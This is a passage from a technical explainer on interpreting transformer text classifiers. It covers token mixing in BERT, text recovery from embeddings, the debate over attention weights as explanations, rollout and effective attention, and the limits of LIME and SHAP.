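By this measure, a typical token accounts for less than a third of its own vector after just one layer. The final share of 10.7% is still well above an equal split, which would give each token less than 2% because the sentence pairs average more than 50 tokens. Most of the rest comes from nearby words, although distant ones contribute more in the later layers. The token remains the largest single contributor to its vector at 70% of positions. At the other 30%, a heat map that colours each word by the score of its position would colour a word that is not the largest contributor to the vector being scored.

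The vector for the marker at the start of the text, by contrast, draws mostly on the words around the boundary between the two sentences, especially the tokens directly before and after the separator. This makes sense for BERT before fine-tuning, because it was pretrained partly to predict from this vector whether the second sentence actually followed the first.

### A small share can still identify the word

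Brunner and colleagues then tested whether they could identify the original token at a position from its vector. They trained a linear map from the last-layer vectors to the input embeddings and tested it on texts not used in training. For each vector, they found the input embedding in the same text that was closest to the map's output. This identified the right token 93% of the time.

The task is easier than it sounds because the search covers only the tokens of one sentence pair, not BERT's whole vocabulary. The input embeddings also encode position, which could help the map. Brunner and colleagues doubt that position explains the result, since earlier research found that BERT discards much of this information after layer 3. Recovering a neighbouring token from the same vector worked much less well.

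A token is easy to recover even when it makes up only about a tenth of its vector, because identifying it takes only a small but distinct trace. Suppose a number stores the context in its hundreds and the word in its last digit. In 907, the last digit makes up less than 1% of the total, but anyone can still read it exactly. BERT's training encourages it to keep such a trace. As Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) note in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, BERT has to reproduce ordinary tokens as well as predict hidden ones.

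### Other measures give other shares

Hidden Token Attribution has the weaknesses of other gradient-based methods. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to an embedding, whereas deleting or replacing a word is a large change. The formula also keeps only the size of the effect and discards its direction. Brunner and colleagues chose this deliberately because they were studying vectors, not decisions. As a result, a change counts in full even if it lies in a direction the classifier ignores, so a word could account for 10.7% of a vector and contribute nothing to the log-odds.

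Kobayashi and colleagues measured mixing without gradients. They split each position's output from an attention step exactly into the part that came from that position, including the vector already there, and the part that came from other positions. They then compared the lengths of the two parts. In BERT-base, other positions contributed 18.8% on average in each attention step. The figure would be 97.1% if calculated from attention weights alone, because these leave out the vector already in place, which is much larger than what attention adds to it.

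Kobayashi and colleagues find that a position keeps 81% of its vector in an average attention step, while Hidden Token Attribution finds that a token keeps 31% after the first layer. Part of the gap arises because Kobayashi and colleagues look at one attention step at a time, leave out the feed-forward steps and average over all 12 layers. The arithmetic also differs, though neither method is wrong. Kobayashi and colleagues add the other tokens' vectors and then measure the result, while Hidden Token Attribution measures each token's effect and then adds. Suppose a word's own part has length 7, and each of 49 other tokens adds a vector of length 1, all at right angles to each other. The sum of the 49 vectors has length √49 = 7, so the word's share is one half. Adding their lengths instead gives 49, so the word's share is 7/56, or 12.5%.

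*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) also analyses the whole attention step, combines the results across layers, and reports more faithful explanations than gradient-based methods give. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) extends the analysis to the feed-forward step. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) studied GPT-2 Medium, a model that generates text, and found that the part of each vector that comes from the input embedding keeps a length of about 3.1, while the part the network adds grows from 6.3 to 9.7 over the layers. The two parts point in partly opposite directions, so they partly cancel, and it isn't clear what a percentage share would mean.

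The 10.7% figure is therefore best read as one reasonable measurement of BERT, not as the amount of "film" left in the vector. The case against treating positions as words does not depend on it, because even if each attention step brought in only 19% from other positions, 12 steps in a row would mix the text thoroughly.

### Recovering the whole text

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) proves that, in a large class of language models, two different prompts produce different vectors at the last position with probability 1, despite all this mixing. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Researchers had often assumed that transformers lose information about the text, because normalisation and attention can each turn different inputs into the same output.

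The proof starts with two fixed prompts and treats the squared distance between their last vectors as a function of the model's parameters.

1. The network consists of smooth operations such as multiplication, exponentials and division by a positive number. This makes the distance a real-analytic function, meaning that near every point it equals a power series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, in the way that a curve drawn on a sheet of paper has no area.
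2. The distance is not zero everywhere, because one can construct parameters that separate the prompts. If the prompts differ in their last token, switch off everything except the input embeddings. If they differ earlier, set one attention head to look almost entirely at the first difference.
3. Training starts from random parameters, and the chance that these fall exactly on a set of measure zero is zero. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the same holds for all pairs at once.
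4. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend the space of parameters, but it cannot squash a region with volume into a set without any, except at starting points that themselves have probability zero. After any finite number of steps, the chance of a collision is still zero.

The theorem's conditions matter for text classifiers. It covers only models in which each position draws on itself and earlier positions, which excludes BERT. It applies to the vector at the last position, not to an average over positions. The activation function in the feed-forward step must be smooth, so the simplest one, which sets negative numbers to zero, does not qualify. The training result covers gradient descent, on the full data or in batches, but not Adam. Someone can also create a collision deliberately, for instance by giving two tokens the same input embedding.

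The theorem also assumes real numbers with unlimited precision, which computers don't have. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits per number, there are 2^65,536 possible vectors but more than 2^67,000 texts of 4,000 tokens, so some of those texts must share a vector. Still, anyone is unlikely to find such a pair by accident. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs from 100,000 prompts in six language models and found no collisions. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, added every possible next token to each and compared over 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found none in Llama 3 or Qwen models either, even after rounding the vectors to 8 bits.

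The team's algorithm, SipIt, reconstructs the text using the model and the vectors at every position of one layer. The first vector depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries tokens from the vocabulary until one reproduces that vector. It then uses the known first token to find the second in the same way, and so on. For a text of T tokens and a vocabulary of V, this takes at most T × V attempts, and SipIt uses gradients to try likely tokens first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds, compared with more than an hour when it tried tokens in random order. The method would not work on BERT, where even the first vector depends on the whole text. Recovering a prompt from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but the team leaves finding an efficient algorithm to future work.

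In 2023, Morris and colleagues tested how much text can be recovered from pooled vectors, the kind that text classifiers use. They trained a program called vec2text, which guesses a text from its embedding, computes the embedding of the guess, and uses the difference between the two embeddings to improve the guess. In their best setting, it recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly, according to *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026).

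Information can be present in a vector and still be hard to read. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) studied words and names that Llama models split into several tokens, such as "northeastern", which becomes "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". At the last of these tokens, a probe's accuracy at recovering the current and previous tokens drops quickly in the early layers. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that the vectors differ but not by how much.

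### Why recovery does not divide the credit

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that the last vector faithfully encodes the full input, and that this gives probing and causal analysis a sound foundation. Their result does show that when a probe fails to find a token in such a vector, the information is still there. But even if nothing is lost in the mixing, it doesn't follow that one can undo it and work out how much each word contributed to a decision.

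Anyone who wants to explain a classification already has the text, so reconstructing "not a good film" from its vector gives them no new information. They want to know how each word affected the score, which depends on the classifier as well as the vector. For example, a sentiment classifier and a topic classifier can use the same frozen vector for this review, but "film" should get most of the credit for the topic "cinema" and little or none for the negative label. Information recovered from the vector alone therefore can't determine how much credit each word should get.

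Injectivity also doesn't show how much credit a word deserves. Credit depends on how much difference the word made, but injectivity requires only that changing a token change the vector, even if only in the ninth decimal place. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof from a model's vectors to its output, the probabilities it gives to every possible next token. So in principle these probabilities also identify every word of the prompt, including words that had almost no effect on them.

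Even someone who knows the input and the classifier completely must still choose a comparison to measure a word's contribution. In the small model with the extra unit for "not" and "good", every weight was known, but "good" still had three different contributions, each correct for a different comparison. More information would not have settled which comparison to use, because that depends on the question being asked.

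Relying on what one can recover carries a further danger. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a popular test of whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers look for a map between the network's vectors and the algorithm's intermediate steps, then swap parts of the vectors between two texts and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The paper proves that if the vectors identify the input, and some other fairly mild conditions hold, a sufficiently complicated map can match any algorithm to any network that solves the task.

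One algorithm in the researchers' experiments completes sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. With complicated maps, even language models with random, untrained parameters, which could not solve the task, passed the test perfectly. The map had enough information to do the work that the researchers then credited to the network. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on a fully trained model. This is a reason to take Brunner and colleagues' 93% more seriously than a result from a more powerful decoder, but it is still a result about what the vectors contain.

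To find out what a network uses, researchers have to change something and watch the output. Amnesic probing removes the information that a probe has found and measures how the model's behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarises the original 2021 study as showing that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how important the information is for the task. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied transformers that count objects in images. In the last layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the vectors at the objects' positions, but replacing those vectors had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors at those positions changed the answer, although a probe could read little about the count from them.

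## Attention weights as explanations

A transformer computes attention weights whenever it classifies a text, so no extra computation is needed to get them. They look like an explanation because they give each position a share of the total attention. Many researchers have drawn them as a heat map over the words and treated the darkest words as the reason for the prediction. In 2019, three teams tested whether this is justified and came to different conclusions.

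None of the three tested transformers. They mostly used recurrent networks, an older design that processes a text one word at a time and updates a vector at each step. Running one such network forwards and another backwards gives every position a vector that can contain information from the whole text. A single attention layer then averages these vectors, and a linear classifier scores the result. With two classes, the log-odds are

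z = b + α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + … + αₙsₙ

where αᵢ is the attention weight at position i and sᵢ is the score that the classifier gives to the vector at that position. A large αᵢ contributes nothing if sᵢ is zero. And if the recurrent network has spread the evidence so evenly that all four positions of "not a good film" have a score near −1.5, the attention weights make no difference, because any weighted average of these scores is also near −1.5.

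### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained such networks on film reviews, news articles, hospital notes and other texts. They first compared the attention weights with two other rankings of the words, one by gradient and one by how much the output changed when they left the word out. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On the IMDb film reviews, attention had an average τ of 0.37 with the gradients, or agreement on about 68% of pairs, and about 0.30 with leaving words out. On forum posts about hockey and baseball, τ with the gradients was only about 0.1. With a simpler network that processes each word separately, τ with the gradients rose to between 0.65 and 0.81 on the classification tasks.

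Next, they kept the vectors fixed and changed the weights. Shuffling the weights at random often had little effect on the prediction. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original heat map highlighted "waste" and the substitute highlighted "was", but the output was the same. For many texts, the search found weights close to the maximum distance from the originals. Notes that the model classified as showing diabetes were an exception, probably because a few words determine the classification.

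The search result is weaker evidence against attention than it seems, because substitute weights would exist even if each vector contained only its own word. In the formula for z, the new weights have to satisfy only two equations, one that keeps the prediction fixed and one that keeps their sum at 1. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, which leaves 177 independent ways to change the weights. The comparison of rankings doesn't have this weakness, and it points to mixing as the cause, since attention agreed much better with the gradients in the network that kept the words apart.

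### Removing positions in order

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) removed positions instead of reassigning their weights. They set a weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and checked whether the predicted class changed. Their models sorted reviews by rating and questions by topic, with five or ten classes. In one design, where the final attention layer weighted whole sentences, neither removing the sentence with the highest weight nor removing a random one changed the predicted class for 84% to 90% of texts. This is partly because texts are redundant. A question about sport, for example, often mentions sport in several sentences.

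They then removed positions one at a time until the predicted class changed, in order of either attention weight or gradient, meaning how fast the predicted class's probability rises with each weight. A better ranking needs fewer removals. The attention order often needed fewer than a random order, but usually more than the gradient order. In 10 of the 16 models that mix information between words, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order on more than half of the texts. In all 16, the texts where it needed fewer outnumbered those where it needed more by at least 1.6 to 1. In models without this mixing, attention did about as well as the gradients or better.

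The test favours gradients because, unlike attention weights, they have a sign. A heavily weighted position may support a different class, in which case removing it strengthens the prediction. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that attention might still identify the positions that push towards one class or another. But people usually read a heat map as showing the reasons for the predicted class, and the weights are a poor guide to those reasons.

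### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison of rankings convincing but objected to the substitute weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights for each text, and no network had produced them. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore wanted the original network compared with another complete network whose own parameters give different attention weights on every text. They also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

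In "Attention is not not Explanation", Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests for recurrent networks. The first fixes all attention weights at the same value. On two news tasks, this lowered F1 by less than one point, so they left those tasks out of the later tests, reasoning that attention can't explain a prediction that doesn't need it. The second test trains the same network from different random starting points to measure how much the attention weights vary. They varied a lot on diabetes notes without the diagnosis, so for those notes, finding very different weights that give the same prediction is only weak evidence that the original weights don't explain it.

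The third test gives the recurrent network's attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. The fourth test trains another network, called the adversary, to match the original network's predictions while keeping its attention weights far from the original's. The table gives F1 scores, including the simpler network's scores with the adversary's weights.

| Network and attention weights | IMDb reviews | Short review sentences | Diabetes notes | Anaemia notes |
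|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, learned weights | 0.902 | 0.831 | 0.775 | 0.938 |
| Recurrent, equal weights | 0.879 | 0.822 | 0.706 | 0.899 |
| Word by word, equal weights | 0.863 | 0.812 | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Word by word, recurrent network's weights | 0.905 | 0.824 | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Word by word, adversary's weights | 0.700 | 0.592 | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The simpler network did about as well as the recurrent network when it used the recurrent network's weights, so those weights tend to be high on words that are informative on their own. The adversary's weights did worse than equal weights on both kinds of film review. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that ordinary attention has learned something an adversary can't easily fake.

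However, the adversary classified the IMDb reviews with an F1 of 0.905, even though its attention weights differed from the original model's by an average distance of 0.615, out of a maximum of 0.69. Its largest weights were on words that are of little use by themselves, so the evidence must have reached those positions from other words. A heat map of the adversary's weights would be badly misleading, and a reader couldn't tell this from the model's accuracy. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that such networks exist and that this should worry anyone who wants a faithful explanation from attention. They mainly defend attention as a plausible explanation.

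Later work disagrees about how easy it is to train an adversary. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that an adversary forced to copy the original's mistakes will tend to rely on the same patterns, so the test may understate how far the weights can move. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022), however, found that the method did not produce different weights on question answering or on inference between sentences. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) takes the middle position that attention maps are useful for generating hypotheses, which researchers then have to confirm by intervening in the network, for instance by switching parts of it off.

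### Why a transformer's weights are not unique

The recurrent networks had one set of attention weights per text. BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and each head computes a set of weights for every position, so a 128-token text produces about 2.4 million weights. Brunner and colleagues, who also measured token mixing in BERT, asked whether even a single head's output determines its weights.

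At each position, an attention head outputs a weighted sum a₁t₁ + … + aₙtₙ, where aⱼ is the attention weight of token j and tⱼ is that token's value vector multiplied by the head's output matrix. In a simplified example, the vectors tⱼ for the text "a good film" are single numbers: 1 for "a", 2 for "good" and 0 for "film".

| Weight of "a" | Weight of "good" | Weight of "film" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
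| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The three heat maps look different, but the rest of the network receives the same number in each case. The proof shows that this also happens in BERT once a text is long enough.

1. Add a change cⱼ to each weight. The output stays the same if c₁t₁ + … + cₙtₙ = 0.
2. A value vector in BERT-base has only 64 numbers, the head dimension. The output matrix turns it into a vector of 768 numbers, but this can't add independent directions. The condition in step 1 therefore amounts to at most 64 independent equations in n unknowns. With 128 tokens, at least 128 − 64 = 64 independent directions of change remain.
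3. The weights must still sum to 1, so the changes must sum to 0. This is one more equation, which leaves at least 63 directions.
4. The weights can't be negative. Softmax never outputs exactly zero, so a small enough step in any of the 63 directions is allowed. The step has to stop when the first weight reaches zero, so if a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, there may be very little room.

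The proof guarantees alternative attention weights only for texts of 66 tokens or more, so it is not an objection to heat maps of shorter texts, such as "not a good film" or most single sentences.

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, found a gap in the argument. A head calculates its weights from queries and keys, which also have 64 numbers each, so it can't produce every possible table of weights. They trained a one-layer transformer on film reviews and constructed 1,000 alternative tables for each of a sample of reviews with 66 to 128 tokens, none of which the head could have produced. This is an algebraic form of Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to substitute weights. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that attention weights are closer to unique than the proof suggests, but that uniqueness is still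 not guaranteed. Random sampling can't settle whether there is an alternative that the head could produce.

They also redesigned the layer with value vectors of 512 numbers, which made the weights unique for texts of up to about 380 tokens. With the usual key size of 64, the new design was more accurate than the standard one on all ten classification datasets they tried. But they tested one-layer networks trained from scratch, and an existing BERT model would need retraining to benefit.

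### Effective attention

Part of a head's attention weights may have no effect on its output, even if the head could not have produced other weights. Brunner and colleagues propose removing this part. They split the weights into two perpendicular components. One lies in the directions from step 2, which cancel out in the sum, and the other is the effective attention.

For "a good film", all three sets of weights in the table have the same effective attention: 0.2 for "a", 0.4 for "good" and 0 for "film". These numbers also give an output of 1, since 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1. But they sum to 0.6 instead of 1, and in other cases some are negative, so one can't read them as shares.

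In BERT, effective and ordinary attention are identical up to 64 tokens and correlate less and less as texts get longer. Ordinary attention in the middle layers is high on the marker that separates two texts, but this peak disappears in effective attention. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, tested this more widely by fine-tuning BERT on five tasks. Compared with ordinary attention, effective attention put less weight on the separator and punctuation on most tasks, and more on nouns, verbs and pronouns. They recommend effective attention as more accurate, although it is slower to compute because it requires a matrix decomposition for each of BERT's 144 heads.

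That recommendation goes a little too far. With the first set of weights in the table, the head's output of 1 consists of 0.6 from "a" and 0.4 from "good", but effective attention would attribute 0.2 to "a" and 0.8 to "good". Effective attention is the set of weights with the smallest length among all those that give the right output. Choosing the smallest makes the answer unique, but it doesn't recover the sum that the head actually computed. The studies also compared patterns of weights, and neither checked whether removing the words with the highest effective attention changes BERT's predictions more.

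### The size of the vectors

A simpler repair is to multiply each weight by the length of the vector it applies to. For the first row of the table, this gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0, which is exactly what each token added. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) introduced this norm-based analysis and applied it to BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia passages. The separator has large weights but short vectors, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between weight and length across its occurrences, so the two largely cancel out. Other researchers had suggested that a head puts its weight on the separator when it has nothing useful to add, and the short vectors support this. Common words also tend to have short vectors, but their attention weights are almost unrelated to word frequency. A heat map of weights alone therefore makes common words look more important than they are.

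Kobayashi and colleagues also used the norms and the weights to infer which German word each English word came from in a system that translates German into English. They compared the results with alignments that people had made, and the norms were more accurate than the weights.

Norm-based analysis and effective attention give similar results for the separator but not for the marker at the start of the text. The marker contributes little when measured by norms, but Sun and Marasović found that it keeps its weight in effective attention. Nobody has settled which result is right, and the answer matters for classifiers that use the vector at that marker.

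Like Hidden Token Attribution, the norms don't account for direction, so two long vectors that cancel each other out both count in full. The norms also describe positions in one layer rather than words.

### Following attention through the layers

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, set out to trace attention back from positions to input words. Their first method, rollout, averages the weights of all heads in a layer into one table W. The network adds the attention output to the vector already in place, so rollout averages W with a table in which each position keeps everything:

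A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

Rollout multiplies the tables of all layers to get each input word's share in each final position. Suppose a network has two layers. After the first, the vector at "good" is 80% "good" and 20% "film", and the vector at "film" is half of each. In the second layer, the position of "film" takes 10% from the position of "good" and 90% from itself. The last layer alone would give the word "good" a share of 10%. Rollout gives it 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 53%, because the vector at "film" was already half "good" after the first layer.

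The second method, flow, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the most that could pass from a word to the final position. It takes far more computation than rollout. By Abnar and Zuidema's formulas, doubling the length of a text multiplies the computation by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow.

They tested rollout and flow on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural, as after "the key to the cabinets". They blanked out each word in turn, measured the effect on the prediction, and compared the effects with the attention scores. The rank correlation was 0.29 for ordinary attention in the last layer, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow, but ordinary attention in the first layer had already reached 0.69. On a sentiment classifier built on DistilBERT, they compared the scores with gradients for 100 sentences. The correlations were 0.09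 for last-layer attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, so all three were nearly useless as a guide to the gradients.

Rollout corrects the mistake of treating positions as words, but only under strong assumptions. It leaves out the feed-forward steps and the lengths of the vectors. Its equal split between old and new information is also a guess, and probably overstates the mixing in BERT-base, where Kobayashi's team later put the share that a position keeps at about 81%. *GlobEnc* (2022) fills some of these gaps by combining rollout with vector lengths and the normalisation steps, and reports more accurate attributions than versions that omit some of these parts. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) still uses plain rollout, but to describe how attention passes information along, not how the vectors change.

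Another problem is that rollout's scores don't depend on the class being explained. It gives "not" and "good" the same scores whether one asks why a review is negative or why it isn't positive, and no score can count against a prediction. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to models that generate text and tested it on question answering. Rollout's average precision in picking out the relevant text was 23%, against 74% for AtMan's own method, which changes the attention weights and measures the effect on the output. Rollout was designed for encoders such as BERT, so this comparison puts it at a disadvantage. *AtMan* also found that flow needs too much computation to run on large models.

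### Learning which weights matter

The repairs so far use formulas chosen in advance. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) instead trains a small network, ExpNet, to turn attention weights into token scores. For each token, ExpNet takes 24 weights from BERT's last layer: the weight from the start marker to the token and the weight from the token to the start marker, in each of the 12 heads. The training targets are rationales, the words that annotators marked as justifying a label. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, marked most of the training texts for two of the three tasks, while people checked or marked the test texts.

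Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks at a time, tested it on the third, and compared the tokens it selected with human rationales. Its F1 was 0.398 on sentiment, 0.468 on grammatical errors and 0.473 on hate speech. The best of twelve existing methods, which included LIME, SHAP and rollout, scored 0.350, 0.356 and 0.396 on the same tasks.

The comparison is less clear than it appears from these scores. On grammatical errors, marking tokens at random scored 0.387, better than all twelve existing methods. Those methods had to mark a fixed number of tokens per text, while ExpNet could mark any number. On a measure that compares only token rankings, ExpNet came first on sentiment but not on the other two tasks.

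More importantly, agreement with people measures an explanation's plausibility, not its faithfulness, and ExpNet's design shows how much the two can differ. BERT's classifier uses only the final vector at the start marker. In the last layer, the weights that the other tokens give the start marker affect only those tokens' own vectors, so they cannot have influenced the prediction. These weights make up half of ExpNet's inputs. On hate speech, a version trained on that half alone matched human judgement better than the full ExpNet, with an F1 of 0.503.

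*ICE* (2026) finds the same separation in larger models. On a dataset with human explanations, its measure of faithfulness was almost uncorrelated with how well attributions agreed with people. The correlation's absolute value was below 0.04 for each of the three models compared. The faithfulness of attention varied widely. Attention in Llama 3.2 had a win rate of 86% on one inference task, while attention in GPT-2 had a win rate of 44% on long film reviews. *ICE* counts any win rate below 50% as actively misleading.

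In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) also treat the weights of each head as separate features, but they train on measured effects instead of human rationales. They remove earlier tokens from a language model's input and record how the output changes. Once trained, their method, AT2, performs about as well as methods that need many such removals for every new text, and it takes much less computation. It avoids ExpNet's main flaw because heads whose weights don't predict any effect on the output count for little in its explanations. But AT2 learns to predict the result of an erasure test, so it has the same weaknesses as those tests.

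## Transformers trained on a task where every word has a fixed weight

LIME and SHAP are popular largely because they work with any classifier, without access to its attention weights or gradients. They run the classifier on many versions of a text with some words missing, and turn the changes in its output into one score per word. But one score per word may not be able to describe what a transformer does. One way to find out is to train transformers on an artificial task where every word has a fixed weight.

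### How LIME and SHAP score two words

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published LIME in 2016. It describes each version of a text by a list z of ones and zeros, where zᵢ is 1 if the version keeps token i and 0 if it leaves that token out. LIME draws versions at random, often thousands of them, and runs the classifier f on each. It then fits a linear surrogate model

g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

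by choosing the weights that minimise this sum over all the versions, usually with a penalty that keeps the weights small or few:

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

The factor π(z) is larger for versions closer to the original text, so the surrogate has to be most accurate near that text. The weight wᵢ is the LIME score of token i.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, approximates Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The Shapley value of token i is

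φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( f(S and i) − f(S) )

where the sum runs over every set S of the other tokens, |S| is the number of tokens in S, and f(S) is the log-odds when the text keeps only the tokens in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the tokens in which exactly those in S come before i. In other words, if one adds the tokens to an empty text in random order, φᵢ is the average change in the log-odds when token i arrives.

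LIME and SHAP give different scores for the small model with the extra unit, which subtracts 2 from the log-odds when "not" and "good" occur together. If "a" and "film" stay in place, "not a good film" has only four versions. Suppose π is 1 for the full text, 0.5 when one word is missing and 0.25 when both are. Without a penalty, LIME then gives "good" −0.13 and "not" −2.13, while SHAP gives them their Shapley values, 0.2 and −1.8.

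| Version | Classifier | LIME's surrogate | SHAP scores added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| not a good film | −1.5 | −1.28 | −1.5 |
| not a film | −0.7 | −1.14 | −1.7 |
| a good film | 1.3 | 0.86 | 0.3 |
| a film | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.1 |

People naturally read both kinds of score as "removing this token lowers the log-odds by this much". LIME's surrogate predicts this, since changing zᵢ from 1 to 0 lowers g by wᵢ. The SHAP scores support the same reading because they add up to the difference between the full text and the empty one, here −1.6. They also solve a least-squares problem much like LIME's, as Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) explain in *More Than Words*. The SHAP problem uses a different weighting, which forces the fit to be exact for the full text and the empty one.

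For a word-count classifier, a word's SHAP score can correctly be read as the amount the log-odds would fall if the word were deleted, but this reading fails for the transformer. "Good" has a SHAP score of 0.2, so by that reading deleting it would lower the log-odds from −1.5 to −1.7, but deleting it raises them to −0.7.

LIME runs the classifier once per version. Exact Shapley values require all 2ⁿ versions of a text with n tokens, more than a billion for 30 tokens, so in practice SHAP also uses a sample. In one comparison on a six-layer transformer, LIME took 3.9 seconds per text and SHAP took 11.6, each with 5,000 versions, while a plain gradient took 0.01 seconds. Because LIME and SHAP sample the versions, two runs on the same text can rank the words differently. Zafar and colleagues reduced this variation by leaving out whole sentences instead of single tokens, because a text has far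 fewer combinations of sentences.

### Adding and averaging

An additive classifier gives each token a weight and adds up the weights. If "perfect" has a weight of 1.5 and the bias is zero, one, two and three copies of the word give log-odds of 1.5, 3.0 and 4.5. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer without information about word positions can't reproduce this.

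1. In a text that consists of k copies of "perfect", every position starts with the same input embedding. All positions therefore have the same query, the same key and the same value vector v.
2. Since every key matches the query equally well, softmax gives each copy an attention weight of 1/k.
3. The attention output is v/k added up k times, which is v for any k.
4. The feed-forward step receives the same input whatever k is, so its output is the same too. The next layer again starts with identical vectors at every position, and the argument repeats through all the layers.
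5. The log-odds are therefore equal for one, two and three copies, which an additive classifier can match only if the second and third copies add nothing.

The only additive functions such a transformer can represent are constants and functions of the first token alone, even if it has more heads or a word's weight can depend on its position.

BERT and GPT-2 do use word positions, so the copies of "perfect" have different input embeddings. Leemann and colleagues argue that this makes little difference in practice, because the feed-forward step would have to undo the averaging for every possible text, and the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, beyond what a network of realistic size can store.

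That argument seems too strong, because a network doesn't have to store a separate answer for each text. A sum is the average multiplied by the number of tokens, and position information can help a network estimate that number. BERT's start marker also helps. If the marker and each copy of "perfect" receive equal attention, the copies together receive 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 of the total for one, two and three copies, and a feed-forward step could convert these shares into counts. The proof treats the marker as an ordinary token, and its argument about identical copies fails when a different token comes first. So BERT may be able to add up fixed weights, at least approximately, but whether it learns to do so has to be tested experimentally.

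### A vocabulary of ten words

Leemann and colleagues trained transformers on artificial texts for which fixed weights are exactly right. The vocabulary has ten words:

| Words | Weight |
|---|---|
| the, we, movie, watch | 0 |
| good, best, perfect | 0.6, 1.0, 1.5 |
| ok, bad, worst | −0.6, −1.0, −1.5 |

Each text is a random string of these words, 15 on average and at most 30. Adding up the weights gives the log-odds, and the label is drawn at random with the corresponding probability. A logistic regression on word counts could learn the task perfectly. The team trained versions of BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 with up to 12 layers and their usual position information, and tested them on texts that repeated "perfect".

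The transformers' output was almost constant however often the word occurred, and adding layers didn't change this. An ordinary network without attention learned fairly well that the output should rise steadily with each occurrence. The true weight of "perfect" is always 1.5, but SHAP explanations of the transformers' outputs scored it too high in short texts and too low in long ones.

One four-layer BERT model gave log-odds of 2.5 for both "perfect" and "perfect perfect", and −2.6 for "worst". To match the first two scores, an additive model with position-dependent weights would have to give "perfect" a weight of zero in second place, so it would also give "worst perfect" a score of −2.6. BERT gave it 0.0, close to the average of the scores for "worst" and "perfect".

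However, these test texts were very different from the training texts. Each model trained on 5,000 texts per epoch for five epochs, and only about one random text in 240,000 has three words or fewer, so the model had almost no chance to learn how a single "perfect" differs from three. For texts of about 15 words, multiplying the average weight by 15 is nearly as good as adding up the weights.

The transformers' outputs on new texts of the usual kind fit this explanation. An additive model fitted to those outputs had a mean squared error between 0.20 and 0.51, depending on the transformer, which is small compared with the variance of about 5.6 in the true log-odds of such texts. The transformers had learned something that resembles addition at familiar lengths but doesn't work on much shorter texts.

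### SLALOM: a value and an importance

Leemann and colleagues propose a surrogate model that averages instead of adding. They call it SLALOM, for Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model. Each token has a value v, which is the log-odds of a text that contains only that token, and an importance s, which determines how much the token counts next to others. The log-odds of a text are

z = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ, with αᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ))

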